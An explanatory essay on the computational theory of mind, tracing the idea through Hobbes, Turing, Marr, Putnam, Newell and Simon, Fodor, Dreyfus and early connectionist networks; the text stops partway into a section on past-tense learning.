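# The computer model of mind: is thinking computation over inner representations of the world?

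## What the claim says and where it came from

The computational theory of mind is the view that the mind is a computing system. On this view, when people see, remember, plan or reason, something in them goes through rule-governed steps, as a calculator does when it adds. Most computationalists, as those who hold the view are called, add that the steps operate on representations, inner states that stand for things in the world. A person planning a walk to the station, for example, works on something in the head that stands for the streets. The view spread in the 1950s and 1960s along with cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, but its roots are three centuries older. Matteo Colombo's *Computational Theory of Mind* (2026) describes it as cognitive science's main paradigm today, and as a cluster of positions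 whose holders disagree even about what kind of computing minds do.

### Three assertions in one

The claim that thinking is computation over inner representations has three parts. The first is that minds have representations, the second is that thinking is computation over them, and the third is that both of these are literally true, as it is literally true that the heart pumps blood. Philosophers have accepted some of these parts while doubting others.

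Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the idea that people think in sentence-like inner symbols, believed in representations throughout his career but came to doubt how much of the mind is computational. According to Marcin Miłkowski's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor came to argue that only peripheral processes, mostly perceptual ones, compute. Anything a person knows may turn out to matter when they form a considered belief, and Fodor thought no computational account could explain that. Stephen Stich, by contrast, granted in 1983 that mental states are about things but saw no use for that fact in science, and he urged psychologists to describe the mind purely as a machine that manipulates formal items. Miłkowski thinks it is consistent to accept computation and reject representations, although most computationalists accept both.

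Computationalists claim that the mind literally computes, which is a stronger claim than that a computer can model it. Meteorologists run computer models of storms without concluding that storms compute. A psychologist could likewise use a computational model of memory for its predictions while taking no position on whether memory itself computes anything. Because they mean their claim literally, many computationalists dislike the phrase "computer metaphor". Michael Rescorla calls it "doubly misleading" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*.

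Rescorla objects to the word "computer" because it suggests a programmable machine like a laptop. An adding machine computes, but nobody can install new software on it. Most of the abstract machines that Alan Turing defined in 1936 to make the idea of a step-by-step procedure precise are not programmable either. So critics who object that the brain is not a general-purpose programmable computer are attacking a claim that computationalists need not make and usually don't. Some have come close, such as Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who hoped to explain the flexibility of human intelligence by comparing it with a machine that can imitate any other. Rescorla objects to the word "metaphor" because computationalists hold that one abstract description can be literally true of both neurons and silicon chips. Their theory is therefore false if brains turn out not to do whatever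 computing requires, whereas a metaphor could still be useful.

### Representation, content, vehicle, computation

A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can get it right or wrong. Suppose a woman at work believes there is milk in her fridge. Her belief is a representation. Its content is what she believes, that there is milk in the fridge. The content determines what the world must be like for the belief to be true.

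The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, presumably some pattern in her neurons. Written numbers show the difference between vehicle and content more clearly than brains do. In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr points out that you can write thirty-seven as 37, as 100101 in binary or as XXXVII. These are three vehicles with the same content. Each notation makes some facts easier to see than others. You can tell at a glance whether a number is a power of ten when it is written in Arabic numerals, and whether it is a power of two when it is written in binary. Roman numerals make multiplication hard.

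A state misrepresents when it stands for something that is not so, as when someone sees a face in an electrical outlet. The possibility of error separates a representation from a mere trace. A tree's rings are only a trace of its age, because they correlate with it but cannot misrepresent it.

Computation is, roughly, a step-by-step change of states according to rules. For example, a child adding two numbers on paper starts at the right, writes a digit, carries the one and moves left, following a rule at every step. Philosophers disagree about what more a physical system needs to count as computing, and some critics think that even a wall would qualify on a loose definition.

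### What neuroscientists mean by "represents"

Neuroscientists often write that a brain area represents faces, or places, or the direction of movement, but they can mean quite different things by "represents". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes three meanings.

On the most permissive usage, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it reliably varies with. A person's heart rate then represents their excitement. This usage suits the early stages of research because correlations can be measured, but it doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image will reach left for a cup on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. Yet their visual states carry just as much information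 about the cup's position as anyone else's. The usage also counts too many things as represented. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a patch of texture, so it represents all three at once.

A stricter usage requires the information to be usable, meaning that it is relevant to the animal's goals and in a format that later stages of processing could use. Signals leaving the retina contain the information that the object in view is a cat, but only a very complicated decoder could extract it. Further along the visual pathway, a simple weighted sum of the cells' activity is enough. Researchers commonly test for usability by training a simple decoder on recorded activity. On this usage, a representation can be wrong relative to a task. Suppose that a brain area responds to electrical outlets exactly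 as it does to faces. If only the information matters, the area represents "face or outlet" and is always right, but if its job is to find other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. However, the researcher has supplied the job and the decoder, and experiments have shown that brains do not use everything a decoder can find in them.

On the strictest usage, a state counts as a representation only if the animal uses it, and the evidence for that has to come from interfering with the state. Intervening on a motion-sensitive area of a monkey's cortex changes the monkey's judgements about the direction of moving dots. Electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, makes people see face-like things, and damage there impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Such experiments are hard to do precisely, since they usually affect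 a whole region and not a chosen group of cells. They can also show that a state has an effect without showing what it stands for, which is the problem theories of content try to solve.

Baker and colleagues decline to rank these usages and recommend each for its own purposes. But the computational theory says that thinking is computation over representations, so it requires representations that take part in the thinking. A pattern that only the experimenter's software reads does not meet that requirement. A good deal of the published evidence that the brain "represents" something shows only that the brain carries information about it, or at most usable information, without showing that the brain uses it in thinking.

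### Hobbes, Frege and Craik

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), already held both parts of the view, that thinking is computation and that it works on inner representations. He took each single thought to be "a Representation or Apparence" of some quality of a body outside us, and he defined reason as "nothing but Reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting (part 1, chapter 5). Adding two names makes an affirmation, such as "humans are animals". Adding a second affirmation, "animals are mortal", makes a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises, and adding many syllogisms makes a demonstration. Hobbes also compared mistakes in reasoning to mistakes in arithmetic. Arithmetic itself is infallible, but people can still add wrongly, and a sum is not correct just because many people have approved it. He thought people reason badly especially when they begin with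 words whose meanings they have not settled, like someone doing accounts without knowing the value of "one", "two" and "three".

For Hobbes, reasoning is reckoning with words, so he concluded that children do not reason until they can speak. Modern computationalists have dropped this restriction, and some apply the theory to how honeybees navigate. Hobbes's view was still bold for its time. Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind* (2023), contrast him with René Descartes, who gave detailed mechanical accounts of perception, memory and emotion but not of reasoning, because he thought it produced genuine novelty.

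Hobbes had no account of how anything could do the reckoning without already understanding the words. The German logician Gottlob Frege supplied the main ingredient in his *Begriffsschrift* (1879), which set out deductive reasoning in an artificial language. One can identify the expressions of such a language by their shapes alone and state the rules of inference in terms of those shapes. For example, if you have the lines "if P then Q" and "P", you can write "Q". A clerk who has no idea what P and Q mean can follow that rule. If the rules are well chosen, true premises lead only to true conclusions, so a process that works only on shapes still respects meaning. Fodor later built on this to explain how a physical mechanism could be rational.

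Frege wrote out valid reasoning as rule-following, but this does not show that people reason by following those rules. Colombo and Piccinini make the same point about Turing's machines. According to them, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts were the first to tie those machines explicitly to the mind, in 1943. McCulloch and Pitts treated neurons as on-off devices and showed that networks of them could perform the logical operations "and", "or" and "not".

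In that same year, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik reached a computational picture of thought by a different route in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He began with prediction. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will hold translates the bridge into numbers or other symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into a fact about the bridge. The engineer can do this without risking a train on it. Machines can make predictions in the same way. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies as the tide does, so its output rose and fell as the water did.

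Craik drew on such cases to define a model as any physical or chemical system with "a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. He proposed that nervous systems contain models of this kind. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, choose the best and prepare for dangers before they arrived. According to *What are mental models?*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had anticipated part of this idea in 1896. He described a reasoner who forms a diagram of what the premises assert and experiments on it in the mind.

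Craik offered the idea as a hypothesis to be tested to find where it breaks down, and he admitted that the physiological evidence was "scanty", little more than volleys of nerve impulses that parallel the stimuli behind them. His picture also differs from Frege's in a way that still divides computationalists. Frege's system relies on rules for manipulating symbols, which need not resemble what they stand for, whereas Craik's tide predictor works because the arrangement of its parts mirrors that of the thing it models. Whether such a device computes, or merely runs in parallel with what it models, depends on how one defines computing.

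### Marr's three levels

Marr gave cognitive scientists their standard way of sorting such questions. His example in *Vision* is a supermarket cash register, which he thinks we understand fully only when we can describe it in three ways.

We need to know what the machine does and why. Marr calls this description the computational theory. The cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what we expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether we pay for them in two piles. Buying an item and returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall. Marr observes that these four conditions define addition mathematically, so they explain why it is the right operation for the job.

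We also need to know which representation of the numbers the machine uses and which procedure, or algorithm. The usual choice is Arabic numerals, with the rightmost digits added first and a carry when the sum exceeds nine. Finally, we need to know what hardware carries out the procedure. A child with a pencil may carry out the same procedure as the transistors in the register. Two programmers once used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that plays unbeatable noughts and crosses, using a standard algorithm that other people had run on ordinary computers.

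Marr's term "computational theory" can mislead, because that level describes no steps. Computation in the sense of rule-governed steps belongs to his level of representation and algorithm. Marr did not always count three levels. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) has four, with an extra one for fitting an algorithm to particular mechanisms.

Marr thought the most important and most neglected question was what a system computes and why, and he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. He and Tomaso Poggio devised an algorithm for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the small differences between the two eyes' images. Experiments on human observers convinced them that the brain does not use it, so they replaced it with one that fitted the results better, without changing their theory of the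 task. A correct description of what a mind achieves is therefore weak evidence about the steps it takes, and the claim that thinking is computation is a claim about those steps.

### Putnam and the octopus

If a procedure can run on transistors or on Tinkertoys, perhaps a mental state can also occur in different materials. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Hilary Putnam (1975) argued that it can. He rejected the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain and proposed that it is a functional state of the whole organism, identified by what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it interacts with other states. Philosophers call this position functionalism.

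He spelled it out with a relative of Turing's machine called a probabilistic automaton. For every combination of current state and sensory inputs, a table lists how likely each next state and each movement is. To be capable of pain is to have a suitable table, which would probably have to include preferences, some capacity to learn from experience and sensors that normally signal damage to the body. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of.

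Putnam's objection to the brain-state theory is that it claims too much. For the theory to be true, there must be one physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that could not occur in any creature incapable of pain. The same must hold for every other psychological state. The theory would be false if an octopus and a mammal shared even one such state, such as hunger, that had a different chemistry in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists, though he conceded that evolution sometimes converges, since octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells.

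Putnam rightly presents this as a hypothesis about biology. Colombo reports that critics now doubt whether the same mental state occurs in different materials, and that this doubt would extend to the computational theory, which implies that it can. Putnam's comparison also has a weakness. He expects hunger to have a similar functional profile across species partly because we use similar behaviour to decide that an animal is hungry. Octopus and human hunger will match when described that coarsely, but they may not match in fine detail. It is not obvious why brain-state theorists should have to compare fine chemistry while functionalists compare rough behaviour.

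Rescorla notes that functionalism and the computational theory are separate doctrines. Functionalism concerns what mental states are, while the computational theory concerns how mental processes work. Fodor accepted the computational account of thinking without accepting a functionalist account of belief.

### The opposing camps

Some opponents reject representations. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland want neuroscience to replace all talk of beliefs and what they are about. Ecological psychologists, who follow James Gibson, hold that a moving animal picks up the information it needs from its surroundings without an inner model. Marr replied that picking up such information is an information-processing problem, and a much harder one than Gibson supposed.

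The more radical connectionists keep computation but replace symbols and rules with networks of simple units whose connection strengths change through learning. Dynamicists prefer equations that describe continuous change in brain, body and surroundings together, and doubt that thinking involves step-by-step procedures. Enactivists regard cognition as the activity of a living body in its environment and think the computational theory was the wrong starting point. Other critics, including John Searle, accept that a machine could carry out any computation but deny that this would be enough for it to understand anything.

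## A clerk with pencil and paper: thinking as symbol manipulation

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and the modern idea of computation began as a description of that person at work. Logicians at the time wanted a general method for deciding whether a given formula has a proof. To show that no such method exists, Turing first had to say exactly what a method is. Turing (1936) did so in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* by asking what a person can do when computing a number.

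### The clerk's table

Turing pictures a clerk writing symbols on squared paper, like the paper in a child's arithmetic book. A tape, a single strip of squares, is enough, since no calculation depends on the page having two dimensions. The number of different symbols has to be finite, because among infinitely many some would look too alike to tell apart. The clerk can also take in only so many squares at a time. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, so you have to compare them figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil. Turing also assumes that only finitely many "states of mind" matter, because among infinitely many some would be too similar to distinguish.

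The clerk's work can be split into steps so small that in each one the clerk changes at most one symbol or looks at another square close by, and may go into a different state of mind. The symbols in view and the present state of mind determine the next step. A finite table can therefore list what to do, and which state to go into, for every combination of state and symbol. A machine with one internal setting for each state of mind could follow the same table.

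Turing argued that a written note could fully replace the clerk's "state of mind", a phrase that might seem to assume the very thinking he was trying to break down. Suppose the clerk does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets all about it. He can carry on later only if he has left himself a note with instructions for doing the next step and writing the next note.

Here is a table for adding one to a binary number. The clerk begins at the leftmost digit, in the state "find the end".

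| State | Symbol seen | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find the end | 0 | 0 | right | find the end |
| find the end | 1 | 1 | right | find the end |
| find the end | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

If the clerk starts with 1011, which is eleven, he first passes over the four digits without changing them, reaches a blank square, steps back to the last digit and goes into the state "carry". That digit is a 1, so he writes 0 and moves left. The next is also a 1, so he does the same. The next is a 0, so he writes 1 and stops. After eight steps, the tape reads 1100, which is twelve. The last line of the table deals with numbers such as 111, where the carry runs off the left-hand end.

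None of the six lines mentions numbers, and a clerk who had never heard of binary notation would get the right answer every time. The clerk treats the same 1 differently in different states, so the state is all he has to remember to keep track of where he is in the job. Turing then showed how to write any such table as a string of symbols on a tape, and he described one machine, the universal machine, that carries out whatever table is written there.

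Turing admitted that his case for the analysis ultimately rested on "appeals to intuition". The analysis has held up well, partly because the American logician Alonzo Church had arrived at an equivalent definition by a very different route. But Turing analysed a person following a method they already had. If he is right, a machine can do whatever people can do by a fixed method. This leaves open whether someone planning a holiday or getting a joke is following a method at all.

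### Searching for a proof

Adding one to a number takes no ingenuity, but finding a proof seems to. In the mid-1950s Newell, the social scientist Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw set out to mechanise the search for proofs with a program called the Logic Theorist. They tried it on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

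A program could in principle find a proof by generating every possible one, but the number of candidates grows too fast for this to get far. Newell and Simon (1956), in *The Logic Theory Machine*, relied instead on heuristics, rules of thumb that often help and sometimes fail, and modelled them on the ones people use. Their program, the Logic Theorist, started from the theorem and worked backwards. One early theorem in *Principia* is that if p implies not-p, then not-p. The program looked for an axiom that it could turn into this theorem, and found "if p or p, then p". Substituting not-p for p gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". Whitehead and Russell define "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so the program could complete the proof by replacing "not-p or not-p" with "p implies not-p".

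When no substitution worked, the program tried an easier problem. To prove B, it looked for a known result of the form "if A, then B" and then tried to prove A. It kept a list of these intermediate problems, and it saved effort by considering only known results whose structure resembled that of the theorem it was trying to prove.

*Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) presents the program's trials as a case study in how anyone solves difficult problems. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems it was given. It found a new and better proof for one of them, theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*.

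So a device that only matches and rewrites strings of symbols can do work that people had counted as reasoning. Its success is not evidence that people reason in the same way. Logicians soon had a systematic procedure that proved all these theorems and many more within minutes, and nobody took that for a model of human thought. To support the psychological claim, Newell and Simon needed to compare programs with people, so they asked volunteers to think aloud while solving problems. They drew many of the mechanisms in their next program, the General Problem Solver, from those records.

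### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon observe that the zeros and ones on Turing's tape are just marks, and nothing in his model makes them stand for anything. They date symbols in the full sense to 1956, when programmers began to store data in lists that could contain the addresses of other lists. An address gives the program access to something else, and they take this access to be the essence of standing for a thing. On their definition, an expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object.

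A physical symbol system, then, is a machine that holds structures built out of such symbols and has processes that create, copy, change and destroy them. Some of the structures designate processes that the system can carry out. Any general-purpose computer comes close to fitting this description. Newell and Simon hypothesise that being such a system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, meaning intelligence with the scope that people show. By "sufficient" they mean that any large enough system of this kind can be organised to be generally intelligent. By "necessary" they mean that any generally intelligent thing, people included, will turn out on analysis to be such a system.

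Newell and Simon compared their physical symbol system hypothesis with the germ theory of disease, a short qualitative statement from which doctors learned what to look for before anyone knew much about germs. They insisted that their hypothesis could be false. As evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, they cited the growing list of programs that could play chess, interpret scenes or handle some ordinary language. As evidence that symbol systems are necessary, they cited the success of symbol-processing models in psychology and the lack of any rival precise enough to test.

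The claim of necessity is much bolder than the claim of sufficiency. If intelligence is computable at all, some program for a universal machine will produce it, so the claim of sufficiency assumes little more than that intelligence is computable. The claim of necessity rules out every other kind of intelligent mechanism. The lack of rival theories was a weak argument for it, because that lack reflected only the state of psychology in 1976. Within a decade, researchers who modelled thought with networks of simple units were offering an equally precise rival.

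### Fodor's language of thought

Fodor came to the same machinery by asking how one thought can lead sensibly to another in a creature made of matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, his book *The Language of Thought* (1975) revived an idea that had flourished in the Middle Ages and then disappeared. Fodor argued that the best psychological theories of his day already assumed an inner language. For example, theories that people learn concepts by testing hypotheses assumed a language in which to frame the hypotheses. He concluded that our good reasons for accepting such theories are also good reasons to accept that this language exists.

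The inner language, often called Mentalese, is not English or any other language people speak. It has simple symbols, presumably carried by patterns in the brain, and rules for combining them into sentences. A sentence's meaning depends on what its parts mean and how they are arranged. To believe that there is no coffee at home is to have a sentence with that meaning stored in the way that makes it a belief, and to wish that there were none is to have the same sentence in a different role.

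*The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2025) describes a train of thought like this one. Someone believes that there is no more coffee at home, and that when there is none they should stop at the shop on the way back from work. They conclude, without effort, that they should stop at the shop. The conclusion makes sense given these beliefs, and they also cause it. This is puzzling, because physical causes do not respond to meaning. A neuron responds to chemicals and electrical charge, not to whether a belief is about coffee.

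Fodor's solution combines Frege's rules, which apply only to the shapes of sentences, with Turing's demonstration that a mechanism can follow any definite rule about shapes. A brain that contained sentences of the right shapes, and went from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" because of those shapes alone, would move from true beliefs only to other true beliefs. It would behave as if it responded to meaning, though it responded only to form. The rule is built into the mechanism, so nobody inside the head has to read the sentences, just as nobody inside an adding machine reads the digits.

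This account remains the strongest reason to take the language of thought seriously, because it shows how reasoning could be mechanical. It does not explain what makes a symbol in the head stand for coffee, a gap John Searle later attacked. It also covers only part of reasoning, since logic determines which conclusions follow from a set of beliefs but not which of the endlessly many valid ones are worth drawing.

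### Productivity and systematicity

Fodor and his allies argued that people have such a language from what people are able to think. Their argument from productivity starts with the fact that people keep having thoughts nobody has had before. Porot and Mandelbaum's example is the question of how many kilograms of fresh citrus reach Antarctic research stations each year. There also seems to be no longest thought. Anyone who can think that Jo went to the shop and then to the park can add that Jo went back to the shop, and so on. Yet people have a finite stock of concepts. The only way to get unlimited thoughts from a finite stock, the argument goes, is to combine parts by rules that apply again to their own results, as the grammar of a language does.

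The weak point is the word "unlimited". Lives are short and memory is small, so nobody has ever had more than a finite number of thoughts, and the unlimited capacity is an idealisation. Defenders reply that the limits come from the resources available to the machinery, not the machinery itself, much as a pocket calculator has a rule for adding any two numbers but can display only eight digits. This is a reasonable description of a calculator, because we can open it and find the rule, but the reply assumes that thought has such a rule, which the argument was supposed to establish.

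In 1988, Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn put more weight on systematicity, chiefly as an objection to network models. Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise, and the same holds for virtually any relation between two things. This would be a remarkable coincidence if each thought were a separate unstructured state, but we would expect it if the two thoughts consist of the same three symbols in different positions. The argument doesn't assume infinite capacities, so it avoids the objection to the argument from productivity.

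A related argument starts from the observation that people who can make one inference can also make others of the same form. Anyone who can infer that it is cold from "it is cold and wet and dark" can also infer it from "it is cold and wet", and a single rule about the form of sentences joined by "and" explains both abilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* classes all three arguments as inferences to the best explanation, so the strength of each depends on how much better its explanation is than the alternatives.

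Maps, which contain no sentences, are one alternative. The parts of a map that shows the church north of the pub can be rearranged to show the pub north of the church. Systematicity therefore supports the view that thoughts have parts that can be rearranged, but several kinds of representation have such parts. The evidence for systematicity also comes mostly from what people say and from introspection, which can't be used to study infants or animals. For these cases, Fodor and Pylyshyn made a parallel argument about learning. They argued that a creature that can learn to respond when *a* is above *b* can also learn to respond when *b* is above *a*.

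### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole approach. He argued that the early programs did well on puzzles and games because somebody had already decided which facts counted, which is the hard part in ordinary life. A person walking into a restaurant knows what matters there without consulting a list. According to Dreyfus, this knowledge comes from having a body, needs and a lifetime of practice, and no one could write it all down as facts and rules. And if knowing when to apply a rule took another rule, there would be no end to the rules. He thought rules were largely for beginners. A novice chess player may count the value of the pieces, but a master sees at once where the trouble is.

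Some of these objections fail. Turing's clerk needs no rule for applying his table, and neither would a brain with its basic steps built in, so the regress stops. A chess master who is unaware of following rules may still have processes that follow them, just as people are unaware of how they recover depth from the images in their two eyes. Computers later beat the best human chess players by searching enormous numbers of positions. This refuted general pessimism about machines at chess, but it lent some support to Dreyfus's view of people, since people do not play that way.

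His point about relevance is harder to answer, and one part of it can be stated precisely. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem. Suppose a robot knows, as a statement in logic, that painting a block red makes it red. The robot cannot deduce from this that the block is still on the table afterwards or that the door is still shut. Someone has to add a statement for everything that painting leaves unchanged, and do the same for every other action. A hundred kinds of action and a hundred properties would require nearly ten thousand such statements.

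By the 1990s logicians had largely solved this version. For each property they wrote one statement listing everything that can change it, and assumed that the property otherwise stays the same. In the example, a hundred statements then replace ten thousand.

Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of how a rule-follower knows what is relevant. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery. It knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that the bomb will come with it. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They build a third that can tell which consequences are relevant,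 and the bomb goes off while it is listing thousands of consequences to ignore.

Fodor saw this as a basic problem for his own theory. A process that responds to the form of a sentence has only that sentence, and perhaps a few others, to work on. But whether a belief is relevant to a question, or makes one's overall view simpler, depends on everything else one believes. When those other beliefs change, a sentence's relevance may change even though its form stays the same. So the theory's reliance on form, which explains deduction so well, seems to leave out the kind of thinking involved in weighing evidence. Fodor therefore came to restrict the computational theory to the more peripheral parts of the mind.

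One reply is that a mechanism could take a person's whole set of beliefs as its input, which would make relevance a formal matter, but such a mechanism would take far too long. A better reply is that people are worse at finding relevant facts than Fodor assumes. They often overlook such facts and remember them later. If a mind used heuristics to search only the likeliest parts of its memory, as the Logic Theorist did in its searches, it would often get things right and sometimes make mistakes like ours. However, this reply doesn't identify the heuristics people use, and those who tried to write down common sense by hand found the work endless. Language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, now handle everyday relevance well, so it no longer looks beyond any computing machine. But nobody gave them a list of facts with rules for consulting it, so their success does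 little to support the case for explicit symbols, which Dreyfus was attacking.

### The best game in town?

Fodor's supporters used to say that the language of thought was the only game in town. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, make a more modest claim. They accept that minds also use images, maps and associations, and they set systematicity and productivity largely aside. They look instead for six marks of a language-like format:

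- it has separate parts
- those parts stay the same whatever role they play
- it applies predicates to subjects, as "is tall" applies to Mary
- it has logical words such as "not" and "or"
- its sentences are available for automatic inference
- it can represent abstract categories without sensory detail

A representation may lack some of these six properties, but the researchers predict that the properties will tend to occur together. They look for them where language seems least involved.

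Evidence from vision suggests that the mind does not store objects as pictures. People can track several moving objects on a screen while losing track of their colours. After seeing a book, they may remember that it was open but forget its colour, or the reverse, and they sometimes attribute one object's feature to another. If the visual system stored objects as pictures, their features should fade together, because you cannot remove the redness from a picture of a red dog and leave the shape in place. You can, however, delete "red" from the phrase "a red dog" and keep the rest.

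To test for reasoning without words, researchers hide one reward in one of two cups and another in one of two further cups, then show that one cup is empty. The other cup of that pair must contain a reward, while each of the remaining two has only an even chance of holding one. An African grey parrot named Griffin chose the certain cup nearly every time, compared with a third of the time expected from guessing, and did better than five-year-old children. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that some animals reason "A or B; not A; so B". But children of two and a half fail this test, and the psychologist Susan Carey, who helped to design it, thinks that young children imagine one possibility at a time and have no symbol for "or". In another experiment, twelve-month-old infants had to work out by elimination which of two objects was in a cup. Their pupils widened and their eyes darted as those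 of adults did in the same task. This suggests that the infants used logic only if the adults did, and Carey has an explanation for these responses that doesn't involve logic.

Quick, unreflective judgements provide better evidence. When people are asked only whether a conclusion such as "penguins fly" is believable, they are slower to reject it if it follows from the premises (all birds fly, and penguins are birds) than if it does not. This happens even when they have to hold other material in memory at the same time. Logical form affects their judgement even though it does not help them answer the question.

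In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, the psychologist Lupyan objected that reasoning by rules "is far more difficult than it should be" if logical symbols underlie so much of thought. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) replied in *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* that many errors come from the way people store and revise beliefs, not from the beliefs' format. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because good reasoning then supports it while bad reasoning does not count against it.

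Other critics complained that one can find the six marks almost anywhere. The reply to this is stronger, because evidence could have shown that the marks were missing. Memory researchers once thought that people store an object's features as a single bundle, and if experiments had confirmed this, the case for a language-like format in vision would have failed. On why the six marks should go together, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues admit that "in the end we just don't know what we think".

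The philosopher David Chalmers asked which hypothesis they had defended. *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses* separates the claim that thoughts have sentence-like structure from Fodor's claim that thinking is computation over the symbols in those sentences. Chalmers accepts the first claim and thinks most people in the field do too. On Fodor's view, the smallest items that mean something are also the smallest items the rules operate on, like the digits on the clerk's tape. In most neural networks, the rules operate on units that mean nothing by themselves, and patterns of units carry the meaning. Chalmers argues that such a network can have structured thoughts without being a symbol-processing machine, and that the six marks fit it about as well as they fit Fodor's theory.

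Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that combining parts into a structure is already computation, and that the experiments on quick reasoning show people using the structure as they think. This is enough to show that the structure plays a part in reasoning, but not that the brain's basic operations apply to whole symbols. Measurements of how fast people answer or where they look cannot easily distinguish a brain that handles symbols directly from one whose smaller parts produce the same behaviour.

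## Two neural networks: English past tenses and the game of Othello

In the 1980s a group of psychologists called the connectionists accepted that thinking involves computation and representation, but came to doubt that the representations are symbols. Nothing in their networks of simple units looks like the digits on Turing's tape or the sentences of Fodor's inner language. If the networks are good models of thought, then thinking may be computation over representations that are not symbols.

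### From one unit to a network

The basic unit goes back to the on-off neurons of McCulloch and Pitts. In its modern form, the unit is either on (1) or off (0). Signals reach it through connections, each with a weight, which is a number that may be negative. The unit multiplies each signal by its weight, adds up the results, and turns on if the total is above a threshold. A unit with two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 1.5 turns on only when both inputs are on, so it performs "and". If the threshold is 0.5 instead, it performs "or". A unit with one input, a weight of −1 and a threshold of −0.5 performs "not".

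Engineers could build any logic circuit from these three units, but somebody would have to choose the weights. The neuroscientist Romain Brette has objected that a network's power to compute anything depends on whoever chooses them. Around 1960 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt worked with a rule that lets a unit learn its weights from examples. If the unit is off when it should be on, the rule adds 1 to the weight of every input that is on and subtracts 1 from the threshold. If the unit is on when it should be off, the rule does the opposite.

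The learning rule can teach a unit "or", starting with both weights and the threshold at 0. When only the first input is on, the total is 0, which is not above the threshold, so the unit wrongly stays off. The learning rule raises the first weight to 1 and lowers the threshold to −1. When both inputs are then switched off, the total is 0, which is now above the threshold, so the unit wrongly comes on and the learning rule raises the threshold back to 0. Switching on only the second input, then switching both off, leads to the same two mistakes and matching corrections. After these four corrections, both weights are 1, the threshold is 0, and the unit is right in all four cases. It now behaves as if it followed the rule for "or", but it contains only the two weights and the threshold.

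No choice of weights will make a single unit come on for "one or the other but not both". That takes at least one further layer of units between input and output. In the 1980s researchers popularised a method called back-propagation, which works out how much each weight in the middle layers contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. The first network below has only one layer of adjustable connections and uses a version of Rosenblatt's rule. The second has eight layers and is similar in design to today's language models, but smaller.

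### Went, goed, went

Children learning English tend to get the past tenses of common verbs right at first, saying "came" and "went". Later many of them say "comed" and "goed", sometimes in the same conversation as the correct forms, before gradually returning to the correct forms alone. During the middle period they can also add "-ed" to verbs they have never heard, so when told that someone is "ricking", they will say that he "ricked" yesterday. Many psychologists took this as good evidence that the children had learned a rule, since nobody says "goed" to them.

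In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland set out to get the same behaviour from a network that contains no such rule. They compared such a network to a honeycomb. A rule describes the honeycomb's regular shape well, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, and the rule is not stated anywhere in the wax.

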